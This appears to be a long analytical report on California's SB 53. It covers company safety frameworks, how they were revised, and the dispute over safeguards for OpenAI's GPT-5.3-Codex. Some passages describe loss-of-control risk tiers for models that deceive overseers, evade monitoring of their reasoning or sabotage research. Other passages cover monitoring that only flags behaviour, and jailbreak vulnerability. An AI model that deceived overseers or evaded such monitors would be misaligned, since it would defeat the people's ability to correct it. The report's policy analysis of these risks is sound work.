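"Quietly" matters because a company violates the law by breaking a promise but not by withdrawing it. Suppose a company has promised to have outsiders test each model before release, but the testers are running late. If it releases the model anyway, it has broken its framework and owes up to $1 million. If it first removes the promise from the framework, then releases the model and publishes the change with a reason within 30 days, it has probably complied. (Leaving the old promise on its website in the meantime might count as a misleading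 statement.) ARI made the same objection.

In the interview with Frazier and colleagues, Rozenshtein asked Wiener whether a company could comply by announcing that it had no safety policy. Wiener said that it could, but that there would be "blowback" and he expected few companies or none to try it. He was relying on reputational pressure, which he had found insufficient when the commitments were voluntary, but a company can no longer avoid that pressure by saying nothing.

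Companies can also make promises that the law doesn't require them to keep. Anthropic wrote the Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy, which may go beyond the legal requirements or differ from them. The law requires Anthropic to comply with the framework but not with promises that appear only in the voluntary policy, although the ban on false statements covers what the company says about keeping those promises.

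Claim (e) is close to the reverse of claim (c), that the penalties are too small or too unlikely to matter, so the same events will be evidence about both. Wiener admitted that enforcement is somewhat harder when private citizens can't sue, but he thought enough people were watching that any company ignoring the law would be found out. The clearest support for (e) would be a case in which a company broke a specific promise, someone noticed, and the Attorney General made the company pay a penalty. If companies instead rewrote their promises shortly before keeping them became expensive, (e) would be only technically true.

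### Claim (f): companies that published little will have to catch up

Senator Scott Wiener's office said that the bill turned voluntary commitments into law "to establish a level playing field". Testing a model and writing up the results takes time and staff, and publishing them can expose a company to criticism. A company that skips these steps can release its product sooner, which creates the competitive pressure that Anthropic had warned about. A rule that applies to every company reduces that pressure.

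xAI was the usual example. Tran noted that critics had faulted the company for opaque safety testing and for not reporting publicly after its chatbot Grok went offline for producing antisemitic content.

SB 53 makes such a company publish a framework, but it doesn't make the company as careful as its competitors. As ARI noted, a company could in effect write in its framework that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risks because it doesn't think they are important. So a framework from xAI would by itself be weak evidence for claim (f). It would be stronger evidence if it named capability thresholds, tests and safeguards as specifically as the better frameworks do. Companies could also converge on weaker frameworks. If no one challenges the thinnest one, every company with a fuller one learns that it could safely promise less.

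The claim also covers only companies above the thresholds. Singer and Phillips-Robins noted that the latest models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, fell below the compute threshold. Yet testing by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) indicated that these models were far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its safety rules) than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Brookings speculated, plausibly, that smaller companies might adopt the practices anyway once customers and investors came to expect them.

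### Claim (g): later laws will reuse parts of SB 53

In his signing message, which IAPP quotes, Newsom wrote that California had an opportunity to provide "a blueprint for well-balanced AI policies beyond our borders". The law firm Mintz (2025) expected other states to follow California's example and thought that the law could shape federal legislation.

Copying SB 53 would save other states work, because its definitions had already been through two years of argument. A governor had signed them and a leading developer had endorsed them. Companies that already comply in California would spend little to follow a similar law elsewhere. States also had few other examples to choose from. MultiState counted 1,102 AI-related state bills in 2025, and only a dozen of them, in nine states, were about the safety of advanced models.

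The first test was New York, where the RAISE Act was waiting for Governor Kathy Hochul's signature. Singer and Phillips-Robins thought that SB 53 might strengthen the bill's supporters, who could now argue that New York should at least match California. MultiState had predicted that Newsom's signature would give Hochul political cover to sign. It added that New York's governor can ask for amendments before signing a bill, so the two laws might end up more alike.

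But laws can become more alike without becoming stricter. As ARI described it, the New York bill required reasonable safety protocols and barred developers from releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. SB 53 does neither. If New York aligned its law with California's, claim (g) would come true because New York had weakened its bill.

Similar wording may not show copying, either. The threshold of 10^26 operations appeared in a 2023 federal executive order and then in SB 1047 before it was used in SB 53. Michigan legislators introduced their own bill, which would require outside audits, before Newsom signed SB 53. Another law that adopted features peculiar to SB 53 would be better evidence of California's influence. These features include the $500 million threshold, the four kinds of critical safety incident, and the rule that lets Cal OES accept a federal reporting requirement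 in place of the state's. Tran considered this last rule the most novel part of the law and called it a form of "cooperative AI federalism".

Later California laws could also build on SB 53. Tran described the Department of Technology's yearly recommendations as a feedback loop to keep the law current, and they give legislators a regular occasion to reconsider the definitions. The state's record on privacy gives claim (g) some support, since California followed its 2018 privacy act with a second one in 2020. The federal record gives it much less. Wiener told Frazier and colleagues that California had passed laws on data privacy and net neutrality (the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike) in 2018, and that in 2025 there was still no federal law on either.

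### Claim (h): companies will accept more rules or ask for them

A company can have selfish reasons to want more regulation. Once it is paying for tests and reports, it loses little from a law that makes its competitors pay for them too. It may also prefer one national rule to many state rules, or expect that smaller rivals will struggle to comply. After a serious accident, it may want to help write the law that follows.

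In 2025 there was little sign of this beyond Anthropic, which Tran called the only major developer to support SB 53 openly. In its endorsement, Anthropic asked for three improvements. It worried that a threshold based on computing power could miss some powerful models, and it wanted developers to give more detail about their tests and mitigations and regulators to be able to update the rules.

Tran wrote that OpenAI, Meta and Google had lobbied against the bill, while IAPP reported no public opposition from OpenAI or Meta. Both can be true, because Transformer had heard that the industry was complaining mostly in Wiener's office. Transformer also found that a weaker bill had not won the industry over. Opponents of SB 1047 had objected to its liability rules. SB 53 had no such rules, and opponents complained instead about paperwork, trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws. "Some of these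 folks are just never going to be happy," said Nathan Calvin of Encode AI. Meanwhile, Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman were backing new political funds to discourage AI regulation.

Some critics of SB 1047 came to praise SB 53, including the venture capitalist Martin Casado and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI. According to Tran, they liked it because it was more balanced and technically realistic. That does not suggest they would accept a stricter law.

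*Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), an August 11 letter to Newsom from OpenAI's head of global affairs, urged California to "take the lead" in harmonizing AI rules. It proposed that the state treat developers as compliant if they had signed the European Union's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had already announced that it would sign the code and was already working with CAISI, a federal agency, so the proposal would have added little to what the company had agreed to do.

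A fair test of claim (h) is whether a company asks for a duty that would make it do something new. Some of Anthropic's requests arguably meet this test, though it already published much of the detail it wanted other companies to provide. OpenAI asked the state for stricter rules in August 2026, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

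### Opponents who also expected the law to grow

Many opponents, like supporters, expected the law to lead to stronger rules, but they didn't want them. Albergotti (2025), in *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks*, reported that AI companies opposed even this modest bill because they saw it as the first step down a "slippery slope". They compared it with the California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA), which Governor Ronald Reagan signed in 1970. CEQA looked like a simple requirement to keep development from harming the environment, but it led to long court fights that made it hard to build much in the state, including housing. Lehane warned Newsom against creating a CEQA "for AI innovation".

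The comparison is partly right, since CEQA also works largely by making people study and disclose risks. But much of CEQA's burden comes from lawsuits by opponents of a project, and SB 53 gives outsiders no right to sue. The Legislature would have to add one, and Wiener said in the October interview that such rights are very hard to pass. Any expansion of SB 53 is more likely to come through audits, lower thresholds or a longer list of reportable incidents.

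The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, expected California's rules to spread across the country because the state's market is so large. Its paper, *No Single State Should Dictate National AI Policy*, written before the final amendments, also repeated a warning about "scope creep" from the Chamber of Progress, an industry group, which feared that the Attorney General would later decide who counted as a large developer. Lawmakers removed that power in September 2025, before Newsom signed the bill. Vanessa Day (2025), speaking for startups in *How California just got AI regulation all wrong*, feared 50 different sets of rules. She also argued that when states regulate a new technology first, they often complicate and delay a national solution. If she was right, SB 53 would make a strong federal law less likely.

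The Reason Foundation took a middle position. It valued the law for staying narrow, because that left companies room to experiment and let the state build rules around demonstrated risks instead of hypothetical ones. Yet it too wanted California to keep revising the definition of a frontier model. It estimated that algorithms often double in efficiency every 16 months. At that rate, developers could match a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today with an eighth as many operations four years later, far below the law's threshold. Companies also keep using more computing power, which brings other models above the threshold, but legislators may still have to amend the law just to keep it as strong as it was.

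### Whether a mild first law becomes a ceiling

A first law can also make a second one harder to pass. Legislators can say they have already dealt with the problem, and companies can point to the mild law as an alternative whenever somebody proposes a stronger one. The risk is greatest in Congress, where members could copy SB 53 into federal law and bar states from passing stronger rules.

In November 2025, while Republicans in Washington were trying to override state AI laws, ARI called SB 53 a good first step but "woefully inadequate" as a federal framework. ARI said the law lacked verification, minimum standards, and any power for an agency to update the rules or respond to an emergency.

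Because the text includes no power to update the rules without new legislation, it could be a first step toward stronger rules in California but a ceiling on them as federal law. California passes hundreds of laws a year and can amend this one when it needs to. ARI pointed out that Congress can take years to change a law even when its members broadly agree that they should.

Wiener had a similar fear. He told Frazier and colleagues that it would be "problematic" if Congress passed a "watered-down ineffective law" and used it to override the states. But Broadband Breakfast reported that in February 2026 he said SB 53 itself would make a good national standard. The two statements are compatible if he meant a federal law that states could add to. If states couldn't add to it, ARI's objections would apply to his proposal.

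Anthropic had already proposed a federal law much like SB 53. Its December post called for "flexible, lightweight requirements" that would apply only to the largest developers: published frameworks, system cards and whistleblower protections. It did not call for outside audits or a power to stop a release. Anthropic did want the standards to adapt as best practices emerged, which partly addresses ARI's complaint about updating.

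There was less reason in 2025 to expect the law to become a ceiling in California itself. ARI quotes Newsom as saying that the bill "does a little, not enough", which suggests that he did not consider the matter settled. But politicians can admit that a law is too weak and still decline to pass a stronger one. Newsom had vetoed the stronger bill a year earlier, and the Legislature had just removed the audits from SB 53.

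If other states copy SB 53 and add something California left out, such as audits or minimum standards, that would be stronger evidence that the law was a first step than copying alone, since states could also copy a law that became a ceiling on later rules. If opponents of a stronger bill argue that SB 53 already covers the problem and the bill fails, the law will have started to work as a ceiling.

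## The safety frameworks companies published

From January 1, 2026, every large frontier developer had to have a safety framework online. This made it possible to test claim (a), that the frameworks would restate existing policies, and claim (f), that companies with thin policies would have to catch up. Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on December 19, 2025, and Bloomberg Government described Anthropic as the first major AI company to detail how it would comply. OpenAI published its counterpart, the Frontier Governance Framework, on May 28, 2026, almost five months after the duty began.

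Both companies have said that these documents are their frameworks under SB 53. For the other five companies, the table follows *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), an Oxford Internet Institute preprint that covers the public versions of twelve companies' safety frameworks up to September 2026. Zhu did not sort the documents by their role under SB 53, so the last column is partly inferred from titles and dates.

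| Company | Policy when SB 53 was signed | What followed | Kind of document | SB 53 framework? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | Frontier Compliance Framework, December 19, 2025 | New, kept beside the old policy | Yes, according to Anthropic |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework, May 28, 2026 | New, but partly drawn from the old policy | Yes, according to OpenAI |
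| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework, December 30, 2025 | Old policy, lightly edited and renamed | Probably |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | Revised version, February 2026 | Old policy, edited | Unclear |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, April 7, 2026 | Old policy, much expanded and renamed | Unclear |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | Version 3.1, April 17, 2026 | Old policy, edited | Unclear |
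| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | No later version by September 2026 | Old policy, unchanged | Unclear |

xAI's document is the closest to a relabelled policy. Its new title echoes the statutory term, and xAI published it two days before the law took effect. To measure such changes, Zhu broke each policy into individual commitments and traced each one into the next version. Of the 43 commitments in xAI's August 2025 policy, 39 survived without a material change. xAI strengthened three, weakened one and added five.

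SB 53 doesn't require a new or specially labeled document, so Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon could all have relied on their existing policies if those covered the ten statutory topics. OpenAI may have done the same from January to May, but its new framework names no predecessor, so it is unclear which document bound the company during those months. The Preparedness Framework is the obvious candidate. Which document applied matters for the February dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex model.

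### Which companies the law binds

Epoch AI, a research organization, estimates from public clues that several models were trained with more than 10^26 operations. This conflicts with the claim in Stanford Law School's January essay that no existing model met the compute threshold.

One common way to make such an estimate is to multiply a model's active parameters (the adjustable numbers it uses on each input) by the number of tokens, or word fragments, in its training data, and then by six. A model with a trillion active parameters and 17 trillion training tokens comes out at about 10^26 operations. Companies seldom publish either figure, so outsiders often work from the hardware instead. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second and busy 40% of the time, performs 10^26 operations in about 29 days. The leading companies now have larger clusters, and SB 53 also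 counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the threshold. At least one of these companies had very probably crossed it by 2026.

Each company first decides for itself whether SB 53 covers it, because the law sets up no register and no agency to certify the figures. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for companies' chief lawyers, advises them to work out whether their organization qualifies. It also advises them to settle what the statute's undefined terms mean, such as "discover", which determines when the period for reporting an incident starts. If the Attorney General disagrees with a company, he can sue, and a court would then decide.

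Anthropic and OpenAI accept that they are covered. In its December post, Anthropic counted itself among the developers the law addresses, and OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* makes a subsidiary, OpenAI OpCo LLC, responsible for compliance. Neither company would have much reason to risk penalties if it thought it was below the threshold. The documents from Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are weaker evidence that those companies consider themselves covered, since all four had safety policies before the law.

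The boundary was still being debated late in the year. On November 10, 2026, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a guide to implementing the law. It lists "which companies should be subject to these policies" among the design choices facing California.

### How OpenAI's framework differs from its earlier policy

OpenAI wrote the Frontier Governance Framework to serve as both its frontier AI framework in California and the public summary of the safety plan required by the European Union's code of practice. OpenAI (2026) said that the document applies "relevant parts" of the Preparedness Framework, which remains the foundation of the company's approach.

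The borrowing is most obvious in the risk thresholds. The Preparedness Framework, last revised in April 2025, sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. The new framework has three tiers. For cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons, the upper two match High and Critical almost word for word. A Tier 1 model adds little to what is publicly available. A Tier 2 model can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. A Tier 3 model can help an expert develop a dangerous new one, or complete the whole process without a human when connected to laboratory equipment.

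OpenAI added tiers for loss of control, based on how well a model can act alone, deceive its overseers and escape detection. A Tier 3 model is stealthy enough that monitoring it, including its written reasoning, cannot reliably rule out evasion. Apart from the risks of AI self-improvement, OpenAI calls these tiers "exploratory" and warns that they may change substantially. The framework also covers harmful manipulation, such as election interference, but sets no tiers for it.

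The new framework defines serious harm much more broadly than the Preparedness Framework, which covers thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The new threshold is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, which is close to California's, but it leaves out the serious injuries that the statute also counts. OpenAI did not lower its main capability thresholds to match, so a model that could help someone kill 60 people might pose a risk that fits the definition and still remain in Tier 1.

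OpenAI promises that if the risk remaining after safeguards exceeds "acceptable levels", it will not deploy the model until it has reduced the risk further. SB 53 did not require this promise, but it is now enforceable. However, OpenAI decides what is acceptable by "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", without a numerical threshold. The Attorney General could probably prove a violation only if OpenAI skipped the assessment, or if its own records showed that it considered the risk unacceptable and released the model anyway.

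As Zhu noted, OpenAI's older policy, the Preparedness Framework, lets the company adjust its safeguards if a competitor releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. The new, binding document has no such clause, so its wording is stricter on this point, but the idea of acceptable risk may be loose enough to allow the same adjustment.

Internal use gets the least attention in the frameworks. SB 53 requires a framework to cover the risks from a company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. OpenAI applies its process to models used internally only for that risk, and only "in some cases", which it does not specify. Its framework therefore leaves out other internal risks, such as an employee using an unreleased model to plan an attack. Because the statute sets no minimum, it is uncertain whether a court would find this inadequate.

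Outside assessment remains optional in OpenAI's 2026 framework, under which the company "may solicit and obtain input from external experts". In 2023 OpenAI had promised to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models. Zhu found that the 2025 revision replaced this promise with a discretionary clause on third-party evaluation, and that none of the twelve items in its changelog mentioned the change.

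The section on security is far more concrete. OpenAI describes encrypting the weights of unreleased models in storage and in transit, requiring several people to approve access, logging that access and screening its staff. It also says it runs models in sandboxes (closed computing environments) that restrict outgoing connections by default. An investigator could check these claims about current practice. Outside security auditors also examine how well OpenAI protects its systems, but not whether its models are dangerous.

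The framework's treatment of transparency reports is slightly confusing. OpenAI equates them with the "Safety and Security Model Report" that it prepares for the European code, and says it publishes details in system cards or other reports at launch. It does not promise to publish the model report, so the public will mostly see the system card, which SB 53 permits. OpenAI says little about when an updated model needs a new report, although that is one of the ten topics, except that it "may from time to time" run lighter tests to find out.

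### Why Anthropic and OpenAI keep two documents

Like Anthropic, OpenAI kept its voluntary policy so that it could go beyond the legal requirements or differ from them. OpenAI wants its Preparedness Framework to advance the science of managing severe risks and to keep up with the company's practices, without depending on legal definitions or compute thresholds.

A sensible argument for this arrangement is that a safety team can try an ambitious idea in a voluntary policy without breaking the law if it fails. But the arrangement also prevents the Attorney General from directly enforcing a company's most demanding promises, and the company's lawyers would probably recommend it for that reason alone. At OpenAI, the legal department oversees updates to the Frontier Governance Framework and decides which ones are necessary.

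The documents may be less separate than the companies intend. OpenAI wrote that the two "together describe OpenAI's practices", and its new framework refers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how OpenAI governs deployment. A prosecutor could argue that this reference makes at least the appendix part of OpenAI's legal commitments.

Anthropic's compliance framework describes capability tiers for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and for sabotage and loss of control. Anthropic acknowledged that much of the document was "an evolution of practices we've followed for years". In March 2026 it added provisional tiers for harmful manipulation.

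The document has changed often. Zhu reproduces its changelog, which records three revisions in the first seven months:

- on March 2, 2026, Anthropic revised the risk tiers in all four categories;
- on June 8, it revised the threshold for models that automate AI research and the one for novel chemical and biological weapons;
- on July 24, it revised the automated-research threshold again, to match a change it had made to the Responsible Scaling Policy on July 8.

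In July, at least, the binding document followed the voluntary one, though one might expect the law to hold a company to a fixed minimum while its voluntary policy moves above it. Anthropic has also removed the three earlier versions from the website that hosts the framework, so readers cannot check its descriptions of the changes against the old text.

### The pledge to pause

On February 24, 2026, eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy and gave up its unilateral pledge to pause. This was the most important test of the two-document practice.

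Anthropic had already weakened the pledge once. In the first version, from September 2023, it committed to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to follow its safety procedures. In October 2024 it replaced that commitment with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". A narrower pledge remained until 2026. Anthropic would pause training if a model became as capable as one that required the ASL-3 security standard, its stricter set of protections against theft, and would resume only after it had put that standard in place and established that it was sufficient.

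In version 3.0, Anthropic promises to hold back a highly capable model only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one, and only for as long as it believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic also dropped a commitment to delete model weights as a last resort when it could not secure them.

The compliance framework appears to have preserved neither promise. When a commitment left the voluntary policy, Zhu looked for it in Anthropic's other documents and recorded any that had moved. The commitment to delete weights had disappeared. The pause had become the weaker, conditional promise in version 3.0, and the compliance framework's changelog does not mention a pause. The December 2025 version might have contained one, but Anthropic withdrew it, so outsiders cannot easily check.

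One commitment did move into the binding compliance framework. In its old policy, Anthropic promised plans for auditing its security program, and said it expected these to include independent validation of risk assessments, sample-based audits of the controls and regular attacks by renowned outside experts. The framework states that Anthropic's security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed". The new commitment is enforceable, unlike the old one, but much easier to satisfy.

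Even if the pledge to pause had been in the compliance framework, Anthropic could lawfully have removed it by publishing the change and its reasons. Anthropic explained the change to its voluntary policy anyway, saying it wanted "more realistic unilateral commitments" that were still difficult to meet. In December, it had argued that SB 53 would stop companies from abandoning commitments quietly, but the law was not the reason it disclosed this change.

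The smaller changes were less visible. Zhu counted 86 material changes in version 3.0: 56 commitments weakened, removed or moved elsewhere, 4 strengthened and 26 added. Anthropic's published explanation ran to more than 14,000 words but did not identify 27 of the changes, even in general terms. One of those 27 ended a commitment to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

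### Revisions at Meta, Microsoft, Google and xAI

Meta's April 2026 revision provides the best support for claim (f). It added 57 commitments, more than any other revision Zhu traced, and strengthened 13 existing ones while weakening 11. But Meta relaxed its most important rule. The 2025 policy ruled out releasing a model that reached the "high" risk threshold, whereas the new one allows release if Meta has strong evidence that safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower. Meta disclosed this change in its changelog. It is uncertain whether the law caused the expansion, because Meta had other reasons to rewrite its policy, including European rules.

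Microsoft's revision is a small example of a company lowering a commitment to match the legal minimum. In its 2025 policy, Microsoft promised an explicit discussion every six months of how to improve the framework. In the 2026 version, it promises one at least every twelve months, and it explained that it was "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". SB 53 and the European code both require a yearly review.

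Google's April revision, by contrast, strengthened 10 commitments and weakened 6. The company had made a more notable change on September 22, 2025, a week before Newsom signed SB 53. It had previously defined one threshold for automated AI research as progress well above the 2020 to 2024 rate, such as a doubling. The revised definition refers only to "historical rates". This change came before the signing, so it was not the work of lawyers drafting for a law already in force.

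xAI, the company that supporters most expected the law to improve, rewrote its framework on June 30, 2026. It weakened or removed 24 commitments, strengthened 10 and added 10. The December version had at least contained a measurable condition for releasing a model: a dishonesty rate below one in two on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. This was not a demanding standard, but anyone could check it. The June version replaced it with a general promise to judge whether each risk is acceptable, with a margin of safety.

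Zhu found no changelog, announcement or other explanation from xAI for any of its revisions. If the June document is xAI's framework under SB 53, the company had until July 30 to publish a justification for any material modification. The statute does not define "material modification", and Zhu may have missed a statement. But a missing justification should be among the easier violations to prove, because the Attorney General would not need the company's internal records.

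### What outside assessments found

The Legislature took the voluntary frameworks as its starting point, declaring in SB 53's findings that major developers "have already voluntarily established the creation, use, and publication of frontier AI frameworks". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is the best available measure of those frameworks. It scored twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in AI and in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found a median score of 18%. The paper gives reasons and supporting quotations for each of its 780 judgments.

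That score does not measure legal compliance. SB 53 requires much less than aviation regulators do, and a framework could miss most of the 65 criteria and still satisfy the statute. Companies could therefore comply without adding much of what Stelling and colleagues found missing in 2025.

Zhu's study measures, more narrowly, whether a company's own explanation tells readers what it changed. It covers eight revisions, by six companies, that have such an explanation. The companies did not identify 30% of the material changes. For another 34%, they named the general subject but not the substance or direction, as when Google reported that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Across all twelve traced revisions, including xAI's, 75% of the material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them.

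These figures need some caution because Zhu designed the coding rules and decided the disputed cases, and no other person coded the texts independently. The additional coders were Claude models made by Anthropic, one of the companies in the study. They agreed closely on whether a commitment had become stronger or weaker. They agreed less well on whether a company had announced the change, with scores of about 0.6, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667. The finding that most changes to existing commitments were weakenings is therefore more secure than the exact share that went unannounced.

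Zhu also compared revisions before and after January 1, 2026. By the stricter count, which includes partial announcements, companies failed to identify 60% of changes in the three earlier revisions and 67% in the five later ones. These figures show no sign that the law made revisions clearer, but the comparison is a poor test of SB 53. One of the later revisions was to Anthropic's voluntary policy, which the law's publication rule doesn't cover, and another was by Naver, a South Korean company that SB 53 may not bind.

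Zhu proposes requiring companies to list every material change and its direction. SB 53 requires only a justification, which can explain why a company revised its framework without identifying what changed. Anthropic and OpenAI have gone slightly further by promising changelogs in their binding frameworks, though a changelog can still be vague. Anthropic often publishes marked-up copies of its voluntary policy that show every edit, but didn't for version 3.0.

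It is harder to find out whether companies do what their frameworks promise. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific review by an international group of experts, found in February that outside assessments of compliance "remain limited" because most frameworks were recent, little information was public and there were no standard external audits. Assessments of transparency reports are also limited. Stelling et al. and Zhu both excluded system cards, so neither study shows how well those documents meet SB 53's requirements.

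Some outside testing does take place. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) describes a risk report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the report, which was the first to compare the risks of internal use across companies. Companies grant such access voluntarily, since SB 53 does not require it.

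In the Carnegie guide, Singer, Bateman and colleagues treat the content of the frameworks as unsettled. They include "how detailed frontier AI frameworks should be" among the choices California makes early in implementation, and they want the state to strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI systems. They focus mainly on how to make the law work, so they do not rank companies. Several contributors have since changed jobs. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped lead the governor's working group, is now at Anthropic, Dean Ball is at OpenAI, and Michael Chen is at Cal OES.

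## The first alleged violation, February 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on February 5, 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect. Within days the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by leaving out safeguards that OpenAI's own safety policy required for a model this capable. OpenAI denied the accusation. Nolan (2026) reported the dispute for Fortune on February 10 in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, and thought it might become the law's first test and set a precedent.

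### The model and the missing safeguards

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) announced that the company was treating the model as High in cybersecurity, the first time it had done so for a launch. High roughly means that a model can automate whole cyberattacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful software flaws.

OpenAI was not certain that GPT-5.3-Codex could do either. OpenAI screens models with three sets of tests, and this model was the first to pass its thresholds on all of them. It improved most clearly in simulated attacks on computer networks, completing 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex. Since OpenAI could not rule out High capability, it decided to apply the safeguards as a precaution.

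Most of those safeguards protect against malicious users. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, monitored conversations and set up a program to vet security professionals. On the day of the release, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI was holding back the full programming access that would let customers automate the model at scale. But the Midas Project's complaint was about safeguards against a misaligned model, one that works against its developer's intentions, for example by deceiving its overseers or sabotaging research.

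OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires those safeguards "for large-scale internal deployment". The alleged breach therefore concerns OpenAI's internal use of the model, although the press treated the release as the violation. The internal use seems to have been extensive. In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI announcement that the Codex team used early versions of the model to debug its own training and manage its deployment.

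OpenAI did monitor this use, but asynchronously, so its system could flag bad behavior but not stop it. In the system card, OpenAI conceded that such monitoring "does not protect against harm" in the way that a Safeguards Report for internal deployment would require. In a Safeguards Report, OpenAI explains why its protections are sufficient, and an internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the report.

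### Two readings of the framework

OpenAI gave its defense in a note in the same system card. It said it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous and could suggest that every High cyber model used in-house needs the misalignment safeguards. It said it had meant to require them only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, roughly the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

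Nathan Calvin of Encode AI replied, "it doesn't look ambiguous to me." He accused OpenAI of calling the criteria unclear instead of admitting that it hadn't followed its plan or updated it before the release. The Midas Project added that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them first.

Four passages in the framework bear on the disagreement.

| Passage | What it contains | Whose reading it favors |
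|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for High cyber capability | Misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use, with no mention of autonomy | The Midas Project's |
| Risks of High cyber capability | A model that can bypass OpenAI's controls is dangerous "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy | OpenAI's |
| Possible response to long-range autonomy | A misalignment safeguards report if the model is High or Critical in any tracked category | Either |
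| Arguments that safeguards are sufficient | "Lack of Autonomous Capability" is one of five possible claims | The Midas Project's |

OpenAI's phrase appears in the framework's column describing the danger. The next column lists what OpenAI must do about that danger and does not include the condition. OpenAI's reading requires applying the condition to both columns. There is some basis for this, since a safeguard presumably exists to address the risk listed beside it.

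The list of possible claims causes OpenAI more difficulty. If a model's lack of autonomy is something OpenAI can argue in a Safeguards Report, then it is a way of satisfying the requirement and not a reason to skip it. OpenAI would still have to write the argument down, explain its limits and submit it for review. (The company did tell Nolan that its Safety Advisory Group had confirmed the judgment about autonomy, so it may have done some of this work under another name.)

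In April 2025, long before any law depended on the framework's wording, the LessWrong review *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concluded that High cyber capability would "probably" trigger the misalignment safeguards. In a footnote, the reviewer complained that working out the role of long-range autonomy took some close reading "and the result is confusing". This supports OpenAI's claim that the text was unclear, especially since the reviewer thought OpenAI very untrustworthy on safety and had no wish to help it. But the reviewer's reading was still closer to the Midas Project's interpretation, which also seems to be the better one.

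A more radical defense would be that the framework promises very little. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Daniell and colleagues, 2025) supports this reading with an analysis of which actions the policy demands, encourages or merely allows. OpenAI could also cite the heading of the safeguards column, "guidelines", although the entry itself begins with "Require" and the framework states elsewhere that High models must have sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys them. OpenAI did not use this defense in public, perhaps because it would have had to argue that its main safety policy committed it to nothing.

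### Whether the model lacked long-range autonomy

If OpenAI's reading is correct, the company needed to know whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. It admitted in the system card that it had no robust test or threshold for this. It relied instead on its own experts' judgment and on substitutes such as TerminalBench, a set of tasks that a model performs through a computer's command line.

Some of the substitutes pointed toward autonomy. Mowshowitz reported that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 77.3% on the newer version of TerminalBench, up from 64% for its predecessor. OpenAI itself saw signs of "improved long-horizon autonomy" in the simulated network attacks. CAISI, the federal testing center, had early access to the model and watched it make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours. The Midas Project noted that OpenAI's previous, weaker model had already topped global benchmarks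 for completing tasks autonomously.

Some evidence also supported OpenAI. The model solved none of the multi-stage attack scenarios that the security company Irregular used to test planning and recovery from errors. It also failed OpenAI's scenario in which an attacker has to evade active defenses. A model can work on code for many hours and still be unable to complete a serious attack without help.

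OpenAI's definitions weaken its argument, however. It defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out enough steps to realize a High threat, "e.g., a cyberattack", without human direction. A model can count as High in cybersecurity in two ways, by automating cyberattacks from beginning to end or by finding and exploiting software flaws. The second requires less independence, but a model that can do the first has something very close to long-range autonomy. OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out the first, and it had not ruled out the second either, so it is hard to see how it could be confident that the model lacked long-range autonomy.

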